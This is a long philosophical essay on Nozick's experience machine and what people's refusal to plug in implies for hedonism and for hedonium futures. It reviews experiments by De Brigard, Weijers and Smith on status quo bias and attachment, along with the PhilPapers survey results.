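# The experience machine and hedonium: should our refusal of engineered bliss shape the long-term future?

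## What is the experience machine, and what is it meant to show?

The experience machine is an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences they wanted, while the person believed they were real. In *The Experience Machine*, a short section of the book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers whether they would plug into such a machine for life. Most people say no. Philosophers have long used that refusal against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism were true, the machine would offer a life at least as good as any other, and people who refused it would be turning down what was best for them.

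The same refusal comes up in a debate about the far future. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible from the resources used. In a hedonium future, a civilization has turned much of the matter it can reach into hedonium. Anyone who dislikes the machine will probably dislike hedonium more, since it need not contain even the illusion of a human life. How far that dislike counts as evidence depends on what the machine shows about a single life.

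### The machine in 1974 and in 1989

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book while actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. Customers do not need much imagination to plan their experiences, because companies have researched the lives of many other people and offer a large library to choose from. A customer chooses two years of experiences, lives through them without knowing they are in a tank, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years.

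Nozick's 1974 version of the case asks about plugging in for life, with a break every two years. He rewrote it without the breaks for a 1989 book, *The Examined Life*. The change is usually summarized, less exactly, as a two-year session becoming a lifetime. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, when the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the 1974 wording, 9% of those who refused said something to the effect that coming out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist could give that reason too, so those refusals are no evidence that reality matters.

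Nozick attached conditions to both versions. The machine works, and in the 1989 version its suppliers are "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy". You forget having entered, so knowing that a machine produced your pleasures can't spoil them. If a life without surprises sounds dull, an optional random device supplies some. Other people can plug in too, so you need not stay outside to look after them, and Nozick told his readers not to worry about who would service the machines. He also set aside the questions of whether you can know that you are not already in a machine and whether the experiences inside one make up a real world of their own. He asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture, which almost anyone would leave for the tank. He did not object to a short visit, which might teach you something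 or give you some harmless pleasure.

In 1974, Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging into the machine. First, people want to do things, and the experience of doing them is a poor substitute. Someone who wants to feel what it is like to write a novel usually wants that feeling because they want to write one. Second, people want to be a certain kind of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, so he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines its user to a human-made reality, and many people want to stay open to something deeper. He thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality.

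The appeal to a deeper reality is the hardest of Nozick's reasons to accept. A person who believes that nothing lies deeper than the everyday world will reject it, but can still want to write the novel and be brave. Nozick did not treat his list of reasons as complete, and he tested it by imagining other machines. A transformation machine would make you into whatever sort of person you wished to be. Surely, he wrote, nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something must matter besides good character and good experiences. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live our lives for us.

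The 1989 text adds a case without a machine. A parent chooses a very satisfying life for their child, who grows up to be a proud artist. Critics and friends only pretend to admire the work and laugh about it in private. The artist's partner is unfaithful, the children loathe their artist parent, and the artist never finds out about any of it. Nozick thought few of us would call this a wonderful life just because it feels like one. He also separated the loss of reality from the loss of company. He found it less objectionable for everyone to float in the same tank and share one coordinated illusion than for a person to be alone in a private one, but he still objected to the shared illusion.

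### Theories of what makes a life good for someone

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). They also call this "prudential value", which has nothing to do with caution. Money is good for people because of what it buys, so it has no prudential value of its own. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define well-being as a kind of non-instrumental goodness *for* someone. They add that growing may be good for a plant in some sense, but a plant does not have well-being in the sense that obliges us to consider its interests.

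The case of the deceived artist helps distinguish the main theories. For a hedonist, as long as the deception never affects how the artist's life feels, that life is exactly as good for the artist as one with the same pleasures and genuine admiration and love. That verdict sounds harsh, but the thought behind it has wide appeal. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, traces it to the "experience requirement", the principle that nothing can benefit or harm a being unless it makes some difference to what its experiences are like. It is hard to see how an event could be good or bad for you if it leaves no trace in your experience.

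Hedonism is one of the mental state theories, which hold that only how a life feels from the inside makes it good or bad for the person living it. Another such theory ties well-being to the belief that one is getting what one wants. The artist wants admiration and believes that it has come, so the artist's life goes well on this view too. On mental state theories, winning a Nobel Prize can improve a life, but only through its effects on the winner's mind, such as pleasure or the right beliefs. Any objection that the experience machine raises against hedonism applies to all of these theories.

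On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, even if they never learn of it or feel any satisfaction. The artist wanted real admiration and did not get it, so the life is worse whether or not the artist finds out. People's explanations for refusing the machine lend some support to this view. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives their main reason as wanting to do many things in the actual world, and goes from there to desire theories. On an objective list theory, certain things, such as friendship, knowledge or achievement, are good for people whatever they feel or want. The artist's lack of true friends would therefore be a loss even if the artist had never cared about friendship.

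Textbooks usually exempt desire theories from the experience machine objection. Most of us want contact with reality and the machine would frustrate that want, so a desire theorist can agree that plugging in would be bad for us. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks this exemption is too quick. A few people say they would gladly plug in and have no wish for reality as such. On a desire theory the machine would be best for them, yet most of us feel that they too would be missing something. Nozick similarly held that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. Extending the objection to desire theories is less secure than the original argument, because it rests on a second intuition, about what is good for people whose wants differ from ours. A desire theorist can reject that intuition and say that the willing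 few should go ahead.

### One person's good and the total of pleasure

Hedonism, as defined here, is a claim about what is good for each person, not about what anyone ought to do for others. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the moral view that we should bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, whoever has it. Someone can accept hedonism but reject utilitarianism, for example because they believe promises bind us even when breaking them would produce more pleasure overall. Utilitarians can also reject hedonism if they think well-being consists in satisfied desires.

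A hedonist who cares only about their own good should enter the machine, but a hedonistic utilitarian, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, should usually stay outside. Someone who stays outside may persuade two or more others to plug in, and several blissful lives add more to total happiness than one. To set such duties aside, the Happier Lives Institute suggests imagining that you are the last person alive and owe nothing to anybody.

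The argument for hedonium depends on the utilitarian view, or something close to it. It requires two claims: that pleasure is what makes any life good and pain what makes it bad, and that we should make the sum of pleasure and pain across all lives as favorable as we can. The experience machine bears on the first claim. If pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, a universe designed to produce nothing else may leave out much of what is worth having. Opponents of hedonium therefore cite Nozick's case, although he asked about one life rather than all of them.

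Adding up pleasure over a lifetime raises separate puzzles that are easy to confuse with the one raised by the experience machine. Kraut (2024) discusses the machine alongside "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure but lives for an enormously long time. If small pleasures simply accumulate, then after some thousands of years the oyster has had more well-being than the best human life of normal length. The oyster is under no illusion, so people are troubled here by the idea that quantity alone could settle the comparison, rather than by a loss of contact with reality. Nozick made a related point in 1989 about how happiness is distributed over a life. Given two lives with the same total happiness, most people would choose the one that gets happier over time, for themselves or their children, and would give up a little total happiness to have it. He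 allowed that they might choose differently if the declining life had vastly more total happiness. Someone who rejects hedonium may object to its lack of contact with reality, to judging outcomes by total pleasure alone, or to both, and the experience machine addresses only the first objection.

### Two forms of the argument

Philosophers have not always agreed on how the machine is supposed to refute anything. One version is a short deduction:

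1. Most reasonable people value contact with reality as well as pleasure.
2. So contact with reality is good for people in itself.
3. So hedonism is false.

The second line does not follow from the first, because the first describes what people value and the second is about what is valuable. Most people value wealth, but that does not show that wealth is good in itself or that someone indifferent to it is mistaken. Adding the premise that whatever people want is good for them would close the gap, but that premise is a desire theory of well-being, so the argument would assume from the start that hedonism is false.

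Nozick saw this and said in 1989 that he was not arguing in that way. Bramble therefore reconstructs the argument from two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. Together they imply that hedonism is false. On Bramble's reading, there is no further argument for the first premise. Asking people whether they would plug in is meant to get them to see that it would not be good for them, and nearly everyone, including some hedonists, admits to finding this intuitive.

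The philosopher Fred Feldman has objected that this argument is not in the 1974 text, where Nozick discusses what matters to us and what we would choose, but never well-being. The objection has some force as a reading of that text. But in the 1989 chapter Nozick calls the choice "a question of value" and asks whether plugging in would be the very best life, so the reconstruction fits that chapter well.

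An intuition that nearly everyone shares could still be wrong, so it needs some account of why it deserves trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies one by treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Combined with Bramble's premises it runs as follows:

1. Most people who consider the machine judge that plugging in would not be best for them.
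2. Hedonism implies that it would be best for them.
3. The best explanation of the judgment is that it is correct, because contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. So hedonism is probably false.

This version is more modest, since its conclusion is only probable. It is also the one worth testing, because rival explanations of the refusal lead to different predictions. If people refuse because reality has value, they should still prefer it when the experimenter changes irrelevant details, such as which option they already have. If they refuse out of fear, habit or concern for their families, their answers should change when those influences are removed.

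A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let R be the hypothesis that contact with reality is good for people in itself, and H the hypothesis that hedonism is true. A large majority against the machine favors R over H by the ratio

P(majority refuses | R) ÷ P(majority refuses | H).

Suppose such a majority would be 80% likely if R were true and 20% likely if H were true. The refusals then favor R by four to one. But suppose that plain fear of strange machines would make the same majority 75% likely even if H were true. The ratio then drops to about 1.07, which makes the refusals almost no evidence for R. This doesn't show that reality lacks value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets a stricter standard, on which good evidence for a hypothesis must fit that hypothesis alone. Hardly any evidence in any field would meet that standard, and the argument requires only that the refusals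 be a good deal more likely if reality matters than if it does not.

The argument also depends on the assumption, seldom stated by people who make it, that we have some ability to notice what is good for us. Without that ability, the value of reality, however great, would not explain how people answer when asked whether they would plug into the machine.

### Which premise each criticism attacks

Several critics dispute that people who refuse the machine are judging what would be good for themselves. People may refuse because they don't trust the machine to keep working or its operators to stay kind, and a hedonist would share those worries. They may also refuse for the sake of the friends and children they would leave behind, which is a moral reason and not about their own good. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*,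 argues that both sides have misconceived the case by taking people's reactions to be about prudential value.

Bramble replies that we can ask whether spending a life in a machine that never fails would be best for oneself or a stranger, rather than whether one would choose it. Most people still answer no. The new question deals fairly well with the fear of a breakdown, since it rules one out. It deals less well with moral concerns. People who say that a life in the machine would not be "best" may well mean that it would be selfish or wasted, and they may be unable to set that judgment aside even when told to consider only the person's own good.

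Other critics accept that people find plugging in bad for a person, but argue that something other than the value of reality produces the reaction. The best-known candidate is status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. The main evidence for it is that people's answers change when they imagine already being in a machine. Another candidate is disgust at wires and tanks. Deeper debunking explanations account for why people have an intuition in a way that would hold even if the intuition were false. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that we come to want contact with reality because wanting it tends to make us happy. Roger Crisp suggests that evolution favored ancestors who cared about honesty and real accomplishment. All these proposals are meant to raise the probability that people would refuse even if hedonism were true.

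Bramble thinks that bias in our choices is irrelevant, since Nozick could grant that we are squeamish about the tank and still insist that life in it does not seem best for anyone. Nozick could indeed say this, but as Bramble allows, squeamishness can also bias judgments about what is good for someone. If it does, those judgments are no better as evidence than the choices were. The dispute depends on whether the intuition survives when the sources of bias are removed, and only experiments and better-designed cases can settle that.

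The last premise one could deny is that hedonism implies plugging in would be best. Feldman has proposed a truth-adjusted hedonism, on which a pleasure taken in something true adds more to a life than an otherwise identical pleasure taken in something false. Most pleasures in the machine are taken in false things, so life there might be worse. Although this view is still called hedonism, anyone who adopts it accepts that reality matters and gives up the claim the machine was meant to test, which is that the value of a life depends only on how it feels.

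Two further attempts to block the implication stay closer to ordinary hedonism. The first is that erasing your memory of entering might end your consciousness and start another person's, in which case plugging in would kill you and you would enjoy nothing. The second is that the machine may be unable to supply certain pleasures, such as those of acting freely or being loved by a real person. Bramble raises a difficulty for each. Against the first, a stranger could plug you in while you slept, with no memory to erase, and this still wouldn't seem best for you. Against the second, the missing pleasures would have to be so great that nothing else in the machine could make up for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses both attempts as refusals to accept the terms of the thought experiment, which stipulate that the user survives and that the imitation of love is perfect.

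### How professional philosophers answer

The largest set of philosophers' answers comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran and 1,785 philosophers completed. One question was "Experience machine (would you enter?)". PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,642 who knew the issue and did not skip the question, 76.86% answered "no", 13.34% answered "yes", and 9.81% gave some other reply.

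A separate question asked which theory of well-being respondents accepted or leaned toward. It had 967 answers, and people could endorse more than one theory.

| Theory of well-being | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Objective list | 53.15% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.61% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.72% |
| Other | 24.82% |

The published totals do not show that the 13% who would enter the machine are the same people as the 13% who favor hedonism or a similar view. They might not be, because respondents were asked whether they would enter, and that can depend on more than their theory of well-being. A hedonist with young children may decline, and someone in constant pain may accept despite believing in an objective list theory. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers say that perhaps they should have asked whether entering is rational, but they kept "would you enter?" because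 it was the original question. They also left respondents to fill in how the machine works, so some may have had the 1974 version in mind, others the 1989 version, and others a film they only partly remembered.

The survey shows that philosophers usually refuse the machine, as do the non-philosophers who have taken part in experiments. It is weaker evidence that they are right to refuse. Weijers listed twenty-eight scholars who had written that the machine refutes hedonism or mental state theories, and undergraduate textbooks long treated the question as settled. Many of the philosophers who answered "no" in 2020 were presumably taught that conclusion as students, when they first read about the machine.

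## Is the refusal to plug in a preference for the familiar?

Everyone who answers Nozick's question already has one of the two lives on offer. The machine would replace a life they know well with one they can only imagine, so they might refuse because they are reluctant to change, whether or not they value contact with reality.

### Status quo bias

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews several experiments in which people seem to show status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one, students filled out a short questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, assigned at random. The experimenters then offered every student a swap. Because the assignment was random, about half the students should have preferred the other reward, but around 90% kept what they had.

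A study of electricity customers in California found the same pattern when more was at stake. Some customers had reliable service, and others had a cheaper service with more power cuts. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable power, 60.2% preferred their current service and 5.7% preferred the other group's. Of those with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

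Psychologists usually explain such results by saying that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, puts the ratio at about two to one. Suppose a person's present life contains goods worth 100 to them and the machine offers goods worth 180. By their own valuation they should enter. But if they give double weight to everything they would lose, the loss counts as 200 and they stay out. Someone with the same bias whose life inside the machine was worth 100 would turn down a real life worth 180. The same bias could therefore make people seem devoted to reality or indifferent to it, depending on where they start.

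Preferring what you already have can be reasonable, though. Bostrom and Ord point out that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and it is not irrational to keep a mug you are fond of. That explanation works less well for the electricity customers, since few people grow fond of power cuts. Bostrom and Ord could also set fondness aside because they were writing about ethics, where someone judging a policy should consider more than their own likings. The experience machine instead raises the question of what is good for one particular person, which may depend partly on their fondness for the life they already have. A preference for the familiar is therefore not automatically a bias here.

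### The reversal test and the reverse experience machine

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias in arguments against human enhancement. Their main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence, which many people expect to have bad consequences overall. The test runs as follows:

1. Someone objects to changing a quantity in one direction, such as raising intelligence.
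2. Ask them about a change in the opposite direction, such as lowering it.
3. If they think that would also be bad, they are committed to saying that the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it.
4. Only a few of the possible levels can be peaks of this kind, so it would be a coincidence if the present level happened to be one. The objector owes an explanation.
5. If the objector has no good explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

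The test shifts the burden of proof to the objector, who can sometimes meet it. Evolution has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body, so it makes sense to oppose making it larger or smaller. Americans can admit that the metric system is better and still think that switching would cost too much. A small expected gain also may not justify the risk of a large loss.

Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" for cases where people object to the disruption a change would cause. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and that people take a permanent enhancement to cancel its effects. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to keep intelligence where it is. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence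 rise in that case, it would also have been good to raise it in a world that never had the poison.

The original reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down. For the experience machine, one candidate is the mixture of pleasure and truth in a person's life. People who refuse the machine won't give up most of their contact with reality for more pleasure. Suppose we offer them the opposite trade, in which they lose some of their present pleasure along with a few comforting illusions about their talents or how much their colleagues like them. Someone who refuses the machine but accepts this trade may simply value truth highly. If they refuse both, they are treating the mixture they happen to have as better than the mixtures on either side, which is the kind of coincidence that the test is designed to expose.

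Philosophers writing about the machine have mostly used a simpler method, swapping the starting points. The EA Forum's reference entry *Reversal test* distinguishes this method from Bostrom and Ord's. For example, someone deciding whether to move to a new city can imagine already living there and ask whether they would move back. Adam Kolber proposed such a swap for the experience machine in 1994, twelve years before Bostrom and Ord's paper, and Joshua Greene suggested it independently in 2001. In Kolber's version, now known as the reverse experience machine, you are already connected and must decide whether to disconnect. Kolber and Greene both guessed that most people would refuse to connect, but would also refuse to disconnect if they were already connected.

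The swap can in principle measure the bias. Suppose that a fraction *r* of people would choose reality wherever they started, a fraction *m* would choose the machine wherever they started, and a fraction *s* would stick with whatever they had. Then

- Nozick's question finds *r* + *s* choosing reality;
- the reverse question finds only *r* choosing reality;
- the difference between the two results is *s*.

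This subtraction works only if the two questions differ in nothing but the starting point, and such a pair is hard to write. An exact reversal would start you off in a wonderful simulated life and offer you an average real one. But readers have to imagine that their own life is the simulated one, and most people's lives are only average. If the real world is about as pleasant as the reader's present life, a hedonist has no reason to stay in the machine. Making the real world worse restores the sacrifice of pleasure, but it may turn the choice into one about avoiding misery.

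Weijers reverses Nozick's thought experiment in a story called "the Trip to Reality". At a weekend conference, you learn that you have spent your whole life in a machine. You take a blue pill to visit the real world, which is much like the one you know but a little duller. Nearly all your friends and relatives are in machines or do not exist. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realize that he isn't the person you know as Dad. You can take a red pill to return to the machine and forget the visit. Weijers reports that when audiences hear both stories, far more of them choose the machine in this one than in Nozick's. He concludes that status quo bias best explains both reactions.

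The story changes too much to support that conclusion. People might take the red pill because they miss their friends, not because they dislike change. Weijers replies that this would support hedonism, since the friends in the machine are not real and anyone who goes back for them is putting experience ahead of reality. This counts against the idea that reality outweighs everything else. But Weijers also concedes that people might have a good reason to go back, and if they do, their choice is not evidence of an irrational bias.

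### De Brigard's four versions

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard gave students reversed versions of the thought experiment in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). According to Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), participants imagined learning from a reliable source that they had been living inside an experience machine, and chose whether to stay connected or unplug and lead a different life in reality. De Brigard varied what they would find outside, and about 24 students answered each version.

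In the negative version, the participant was really a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and only 3 of 24 chose to leave the machine. In the positive version, the participant was really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, and half chose to leave. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a set of conference slides, also describes two neutral versions. One gave no description of life outside, and participants found reality about as attractive as in the Monaco version. The other warned participants that life outside was "not at all like" the life they had experienced so far, and about 41% chose to leave.

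The versions differ in how well they can separate a taste for the familiar from a taste for pleasure:

| Life outside the machine | Pleasure favors | Contact with reality favors | Familiarity favors | Chose to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum security prison | Staying | Leaving | Staying | 3 of 24 |
| No description | Neither | Leaving | Staying, if participants expect a different life | About as many as for Monaco |
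| "Not at all like" the present life | Neither | Leaving | Staying | About 41% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | Leaving | Leaving | Staying | Half |

The prison result is the most striking, but it is poor evidence of status quo bias. Anyone who dislikes prison has a reason to stay in the machine that has nothing to do with habit, and a person can think reality matters a great deal without thinking it is worth a life sentence. Nozick excluded comparisons with a life of torture for the same reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless relies on the prison result when it contrasts the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who would leave a machine they were already in.

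The Monaco version is much better evidence. People who care about pleasure, reality or both should leave for Monaco, since the life there is real and sounds more enjoyable than the one most students have. Half the participants chose to stay anyway. Some may have doubted that money would make them happy or had no wish to be an artist, but it's hard to believe that such reasons account for all twelve. Many must have been attached to something about their present lives. We can't tell from the result whether this attachment was irrational. The philosopher Basil Smith argues that it wasn't, because the participants stood to lose specific things of value, such as their relationships.

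De Brigard used the two neutral versions to support the status quo explanation. When participants learned that life outside would be unfamiliar, fewer chose it, as one would expect if they wanted things to stay the same. But with 24 people in a group, each person makes up about four percentage points. If about half chose reality in the version with no description, the drop to 41% comes to two or three students, which could easily be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between the prison and Monaco versions, but that difference mainly shows that people prefer wealth to prison.

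De Brigard also never put Nozick's original scenario to any of these groups. The usual contrast between people refusing to enter the machine and people refusing to leave it therefore compares De Brigard's students with participants in other studies. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers acknowledges this problem. About 84% of the students who answered Nozick's question for Weijers preferred reality, against fewer than 13% in De Brigard's prison version. Weijers says the difference is certainly large, but that it is impossible to know how much of it comes from differences between the groups and the experimental conditions. Results vary a good deal even among studies that ask about entering the machine. When the philosophers Hindriks and Douven tested a shorter version of Nozick's scenario in 2018, 71% chose reality, according to the Internet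 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared with about 84% in Weijers's sample.

### What the reversal can and cannot show

Rowland objects that De Brigard's scenario reverses status quo bias instead of removing it. The bias favors reality in Nozick's scenario because the reader already lives there, but De Brigard asks the reader to imagine already living in the machine, so the same bias favors the machine. If we distrust the answers to Nozick's question because people cling to what they have, we should distrust the answers to De Brigard's too. Weijers had already made the same objection to earlier attempts to fix the thought experiment.

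The objection is right about what De Brigard's percentages mean. Reversing the scenario moves *s*, the share of people who stick with what they have, from the reality column to the machine column, but it doesn't tell us how those people would choose without the bias. If we take 84% as the share choosing reality in Nozick's question and 41% as the share in its reverse, the unbiased share could be anywhere between the two. If the people who stick with what they have would otherwise split evenly, it would be about 62%, still a comfortable majority.

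Rowland's objection works against someone who treats the reversed answers as undistorted and concludes that people don't care about reality. But it doesn't show that the bias is harmless. De Brigard's main claim was that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been living, whether real or virtual, so we can't infer from their answers to Nozick that they value reality. That claim predicts that the bias will push people in opposite directions in the original and reversed cases.

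Rowland has another way to explain De Brigard's results without supposing that people are indifferent to reality. On the view Rowland calls Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism, reality is good for us in itself, but a large amount of pleasure is better still. Someone who holds this view will stay in the machine to avoid prison, because the loss of pleasure would be enormous, and will be much more willing to leave for Monaco. This fits the rise from 13% to 50% in the share of people who chose to leave, but it doesn't explain why the other half stayed. A person who values pleasure most, and reality as well, should want to leave for Monaco, so a full explanation must add status quo bias or some reasonable attachment to one's present life.

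De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates the case against Nozick and names risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a reason why people might refuse to plug in. The two are easy to confuse because an unfamiliar life is usually also a riskier one, and a cautious person would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it. Weijers argues that worrying about risk is irrational here, since Nozick stipulated that the machine works. That may be so, but to remove both influences, an experiment must reassure people that the machine won't break down and also change where they start, because reassurance doesn't address status quo bias and a new starting point doesn't address the fear of breakdowns.

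De Brigard's chapter also discusses users of the online virtual world Second Life, who find meaning and fulfillment in simulated experiences. They are good examples of people who do not look down on virtual life, but they are less useful as evidence about Nozick's machine because they know they are in a virtual world, and the people they meet there are real.

### Weijers's attempt to remove the bias

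Weijers tried to find a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. On August 15, 2012, first-year students in two philosophy classes and two marketing classes each received one of seven versions of the experience machine. The philosophy and marketing students gave similar answers, so Weijers could treat them as one sample. The survey included Nozick's scenario, so its comparisons, unlike De Brigard's, do not depend on results from another study.

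Four of the versions move step by step away from Nozick's case, starting with his 1974 scenario itself. In the version called Self, the student again considered their own life, but Weijers tried to reduce irrelevant influences. In Stranger, the student decided what would be best for a man named Boris, because Weijers thought people judge more rationally when they have no personal stake in the choice. Weijers also wrote versions about a cousin and a friend.

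The last version in the chain keeps Boris but changes his past. He has just learned that all his life he has been switched between a machine and reality without noticing, spending half his time in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one for good. Either way, he will forget having chosen, believe that he is in reality and live equally long. The student is told to assume that the machine always works perfectly, ignore the effects on Boris's family and society, and say what is best for Boris himself. Whichever he chooses, he keeps half of what he is used to and loses the other half.

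| Scenario | Chose the machine | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's | 13 of 79 (16%) | |
| Self | About 34% | About 18 points |
| Stranger | 43 of 82 (52%) | About 18 points |
| Stranger with a split life | 42 of 77 (55%) | About 2 points |

The figure for Self is inferred from Weijers's significance tests, which imply about 34% if that group had around 80 members, like the others. For the split-life version, Weijers gives a sample of 77, which fits the reported 54.5% (42 out of 77). Rowland gives 82, but no whole number of people out of 82 comes to 54.5%, and 82 seems to be the size of the Stranger group.

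Support for the machine rises by 38 points from the first scenario to the last, where most students choose it. Weijers concludes that this last, less biased scenario provides no strong evidence for or against mental state theories. Nearly all of the rise comes before Boris's past changes, though writers often cite it as proof of status quo bias. Only the split life removes the status quo for the person whose life is at stake, and it adds about two points. Weijers reports a p-value of 0.457 for that step, meaning that if the change had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 46% of the time.

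In 2011, Weijers had tested both Stranger versions on philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington, with a different result. Of those who read about the split life, 75 of 124 (60%) chose the machine for Boris, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) of those who read the ordinary Stranger version. The 12-point gap fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). The only difference in wording between the two years concerned autonomy. Students in 2011 read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while students in 2012 read that it only felt that way.

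Weijers's later presentations, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) and the 2019 slides, give the larger number. Both list gaps of 16, 12 and 12 points for the three steps, 40 points in all, under the label "2011/2014". The third gap matches the 2011 sample, not the 2012 one. The slides also give its p-value as 0.025, half the value in the published article, though a one-tailed test on the published counts gives about 0.05. Readers who know only the slides will overestimate the strength of the evidence for the third step.

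The two samples are small enough that chance could explain the difference between their results. Averaging the results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18. Removing Boris's status quo therefore probably has a modest positive effect, but these data can't rule out no effect.

Even those 8 points may not all be due to status quo bias. In the split-life version, students also learn that Boris had his best times in the machine and his worst in reality. Someone might therefore choose the machine for him because he was happier there, regardless of what he is used to. A cleaner experiment would have divided Boris's past evenly without saying where he had been happier.

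The step from Self to Stranger is harder to interpret. A student deciding for a stranger should be less swayed by attachment to their own life, so some of the 18 points may reflect status quo bias. But they should also be less swayed by fear of the tank, worry about their own family and pride in their own plans. People may also think less carefully about a stranger's life than about their own. Weijers's results show that the answer depends on whose life is at stake, but not which of these differences is responsible.

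### How much of the refusal the bias explains

In the 2018 slides, Weijers puts the importance of status quo bias at "?25%?" (the question marks are in the original). This is close to the 24 points that Weijers attributes there to choosing for a stranger and splitting the stranger's life. The published experiments allow several other estimates, depending on which comparison one trusts. The table compares each with the 84% of students who refused Nozick's machine.

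| Comparison | Difference | Share of refusals | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger and split life, 2012 | 2 points | About 3% | Boris was happier in the machine |
| Stranger and split life, 2011 | 12 points | About 14% | Boris was happier in the machine |
| Self and split life, 2012 | 20 points | About 24% | The choice is also for someone else |
| Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario and De Brigard's Monaco or second neutral version | 34 to 43 points | 40% to 51% | Different students and different scenarios |

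The smaller estimates come from the better-controlled comparisons. They may still be too low, because the students choosing for Boris all believed that they lived in reality and may have seen it as the normal place for anyone to live. The larger estimates come from comparing separate studies and include every reason for keeping one's present life, good or bad. It seems reasonable to estimate that the bias explains between a tenth and a quarter of the refusals, and the evidence seems to support no more than half.

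Philosophers probably share the bias toward the familiar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Löhr presented philosophers with several versions of the thought experiment in 2018, they answered inconsistently and did only slightly better than other people. The bias may therefore partly explain why a large majority of philosophers refuse the machine in surveys.

A bias of this size weakens Nozick's argument but does not refute it. In a population of hedonists who would all enter the machine if they were unbiased, most would still enter even if status quo bias kept out 43%, the highest of these estimates. To explain a refusal rate of 71% or 84%, a hedonist has to cite other influences as well. After Weijers had done as much as possible to remove such influences, 45% of the students still thought that Boris should choose reality, even though nearly all his worst experiences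 had happened there.

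## What else might people be refusing to lose?

Even the highest estimate of status quo bias leaves about half of the refusals unexplained. Valuing reality may explain only some of these. People who enter the machine also leave their families behind, and some may fear the tank or doubt that the device would work.

### Attachment to particular people

In 1974, Nozick described a machine that could give people the experience of "making a friend", but he did not mention the friends a customer already has. As Weijers points out, readers can't tell whether those friendships would seem to continue inside the machine.

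Basil Smith thought De Brigard's students were reasonably holding on to people and places they valued. In 2011, he tested his own reversed scenarios. In the neutral one, anyone who left the machine would have to make new friends and get used to a new place, and 71% of participants stayed, compared with 59% in De Brigard's nearest equivalent. *Nozick's experience machine is dead* suggests that Smith's extra emphasis on starting afresh explains most of the difference, though De Brigard's group was so small that chance could also explain it. Smith's participants came from two countries and a range of backgrounds, which is some reassurance that De Brigard's students were not unusual.

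Smith also wrote a version in which the real world contained copies of all the people and places in the machine. If people stay because of attachment, they should be much more willing to leave in this version. Weijers objects that people then lose nothing by leaving, so even someone who cares very little about reality has a reason to go. Comparing the two versions can therefore show that people mind losing their friends, but not how much pleasure they would give up for reality. Weijers accepts that such losses may have made status quo bias look much larger in De Brigard's results than it was, but thinks some bias would remain.

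This attachment doesn't seem to be a bias. Suppose someone offered to replace your child with one who was slightly more fun to be around. You would refuse, and nobody would accuse you of status quo bias, even though you would be turning down an apparent improvement to keep what you have. Loving a person is different from giving them a high rating that someone else could beat. Entering the machine would be a similar trade, because it would replace your family with more entertaining imitations.

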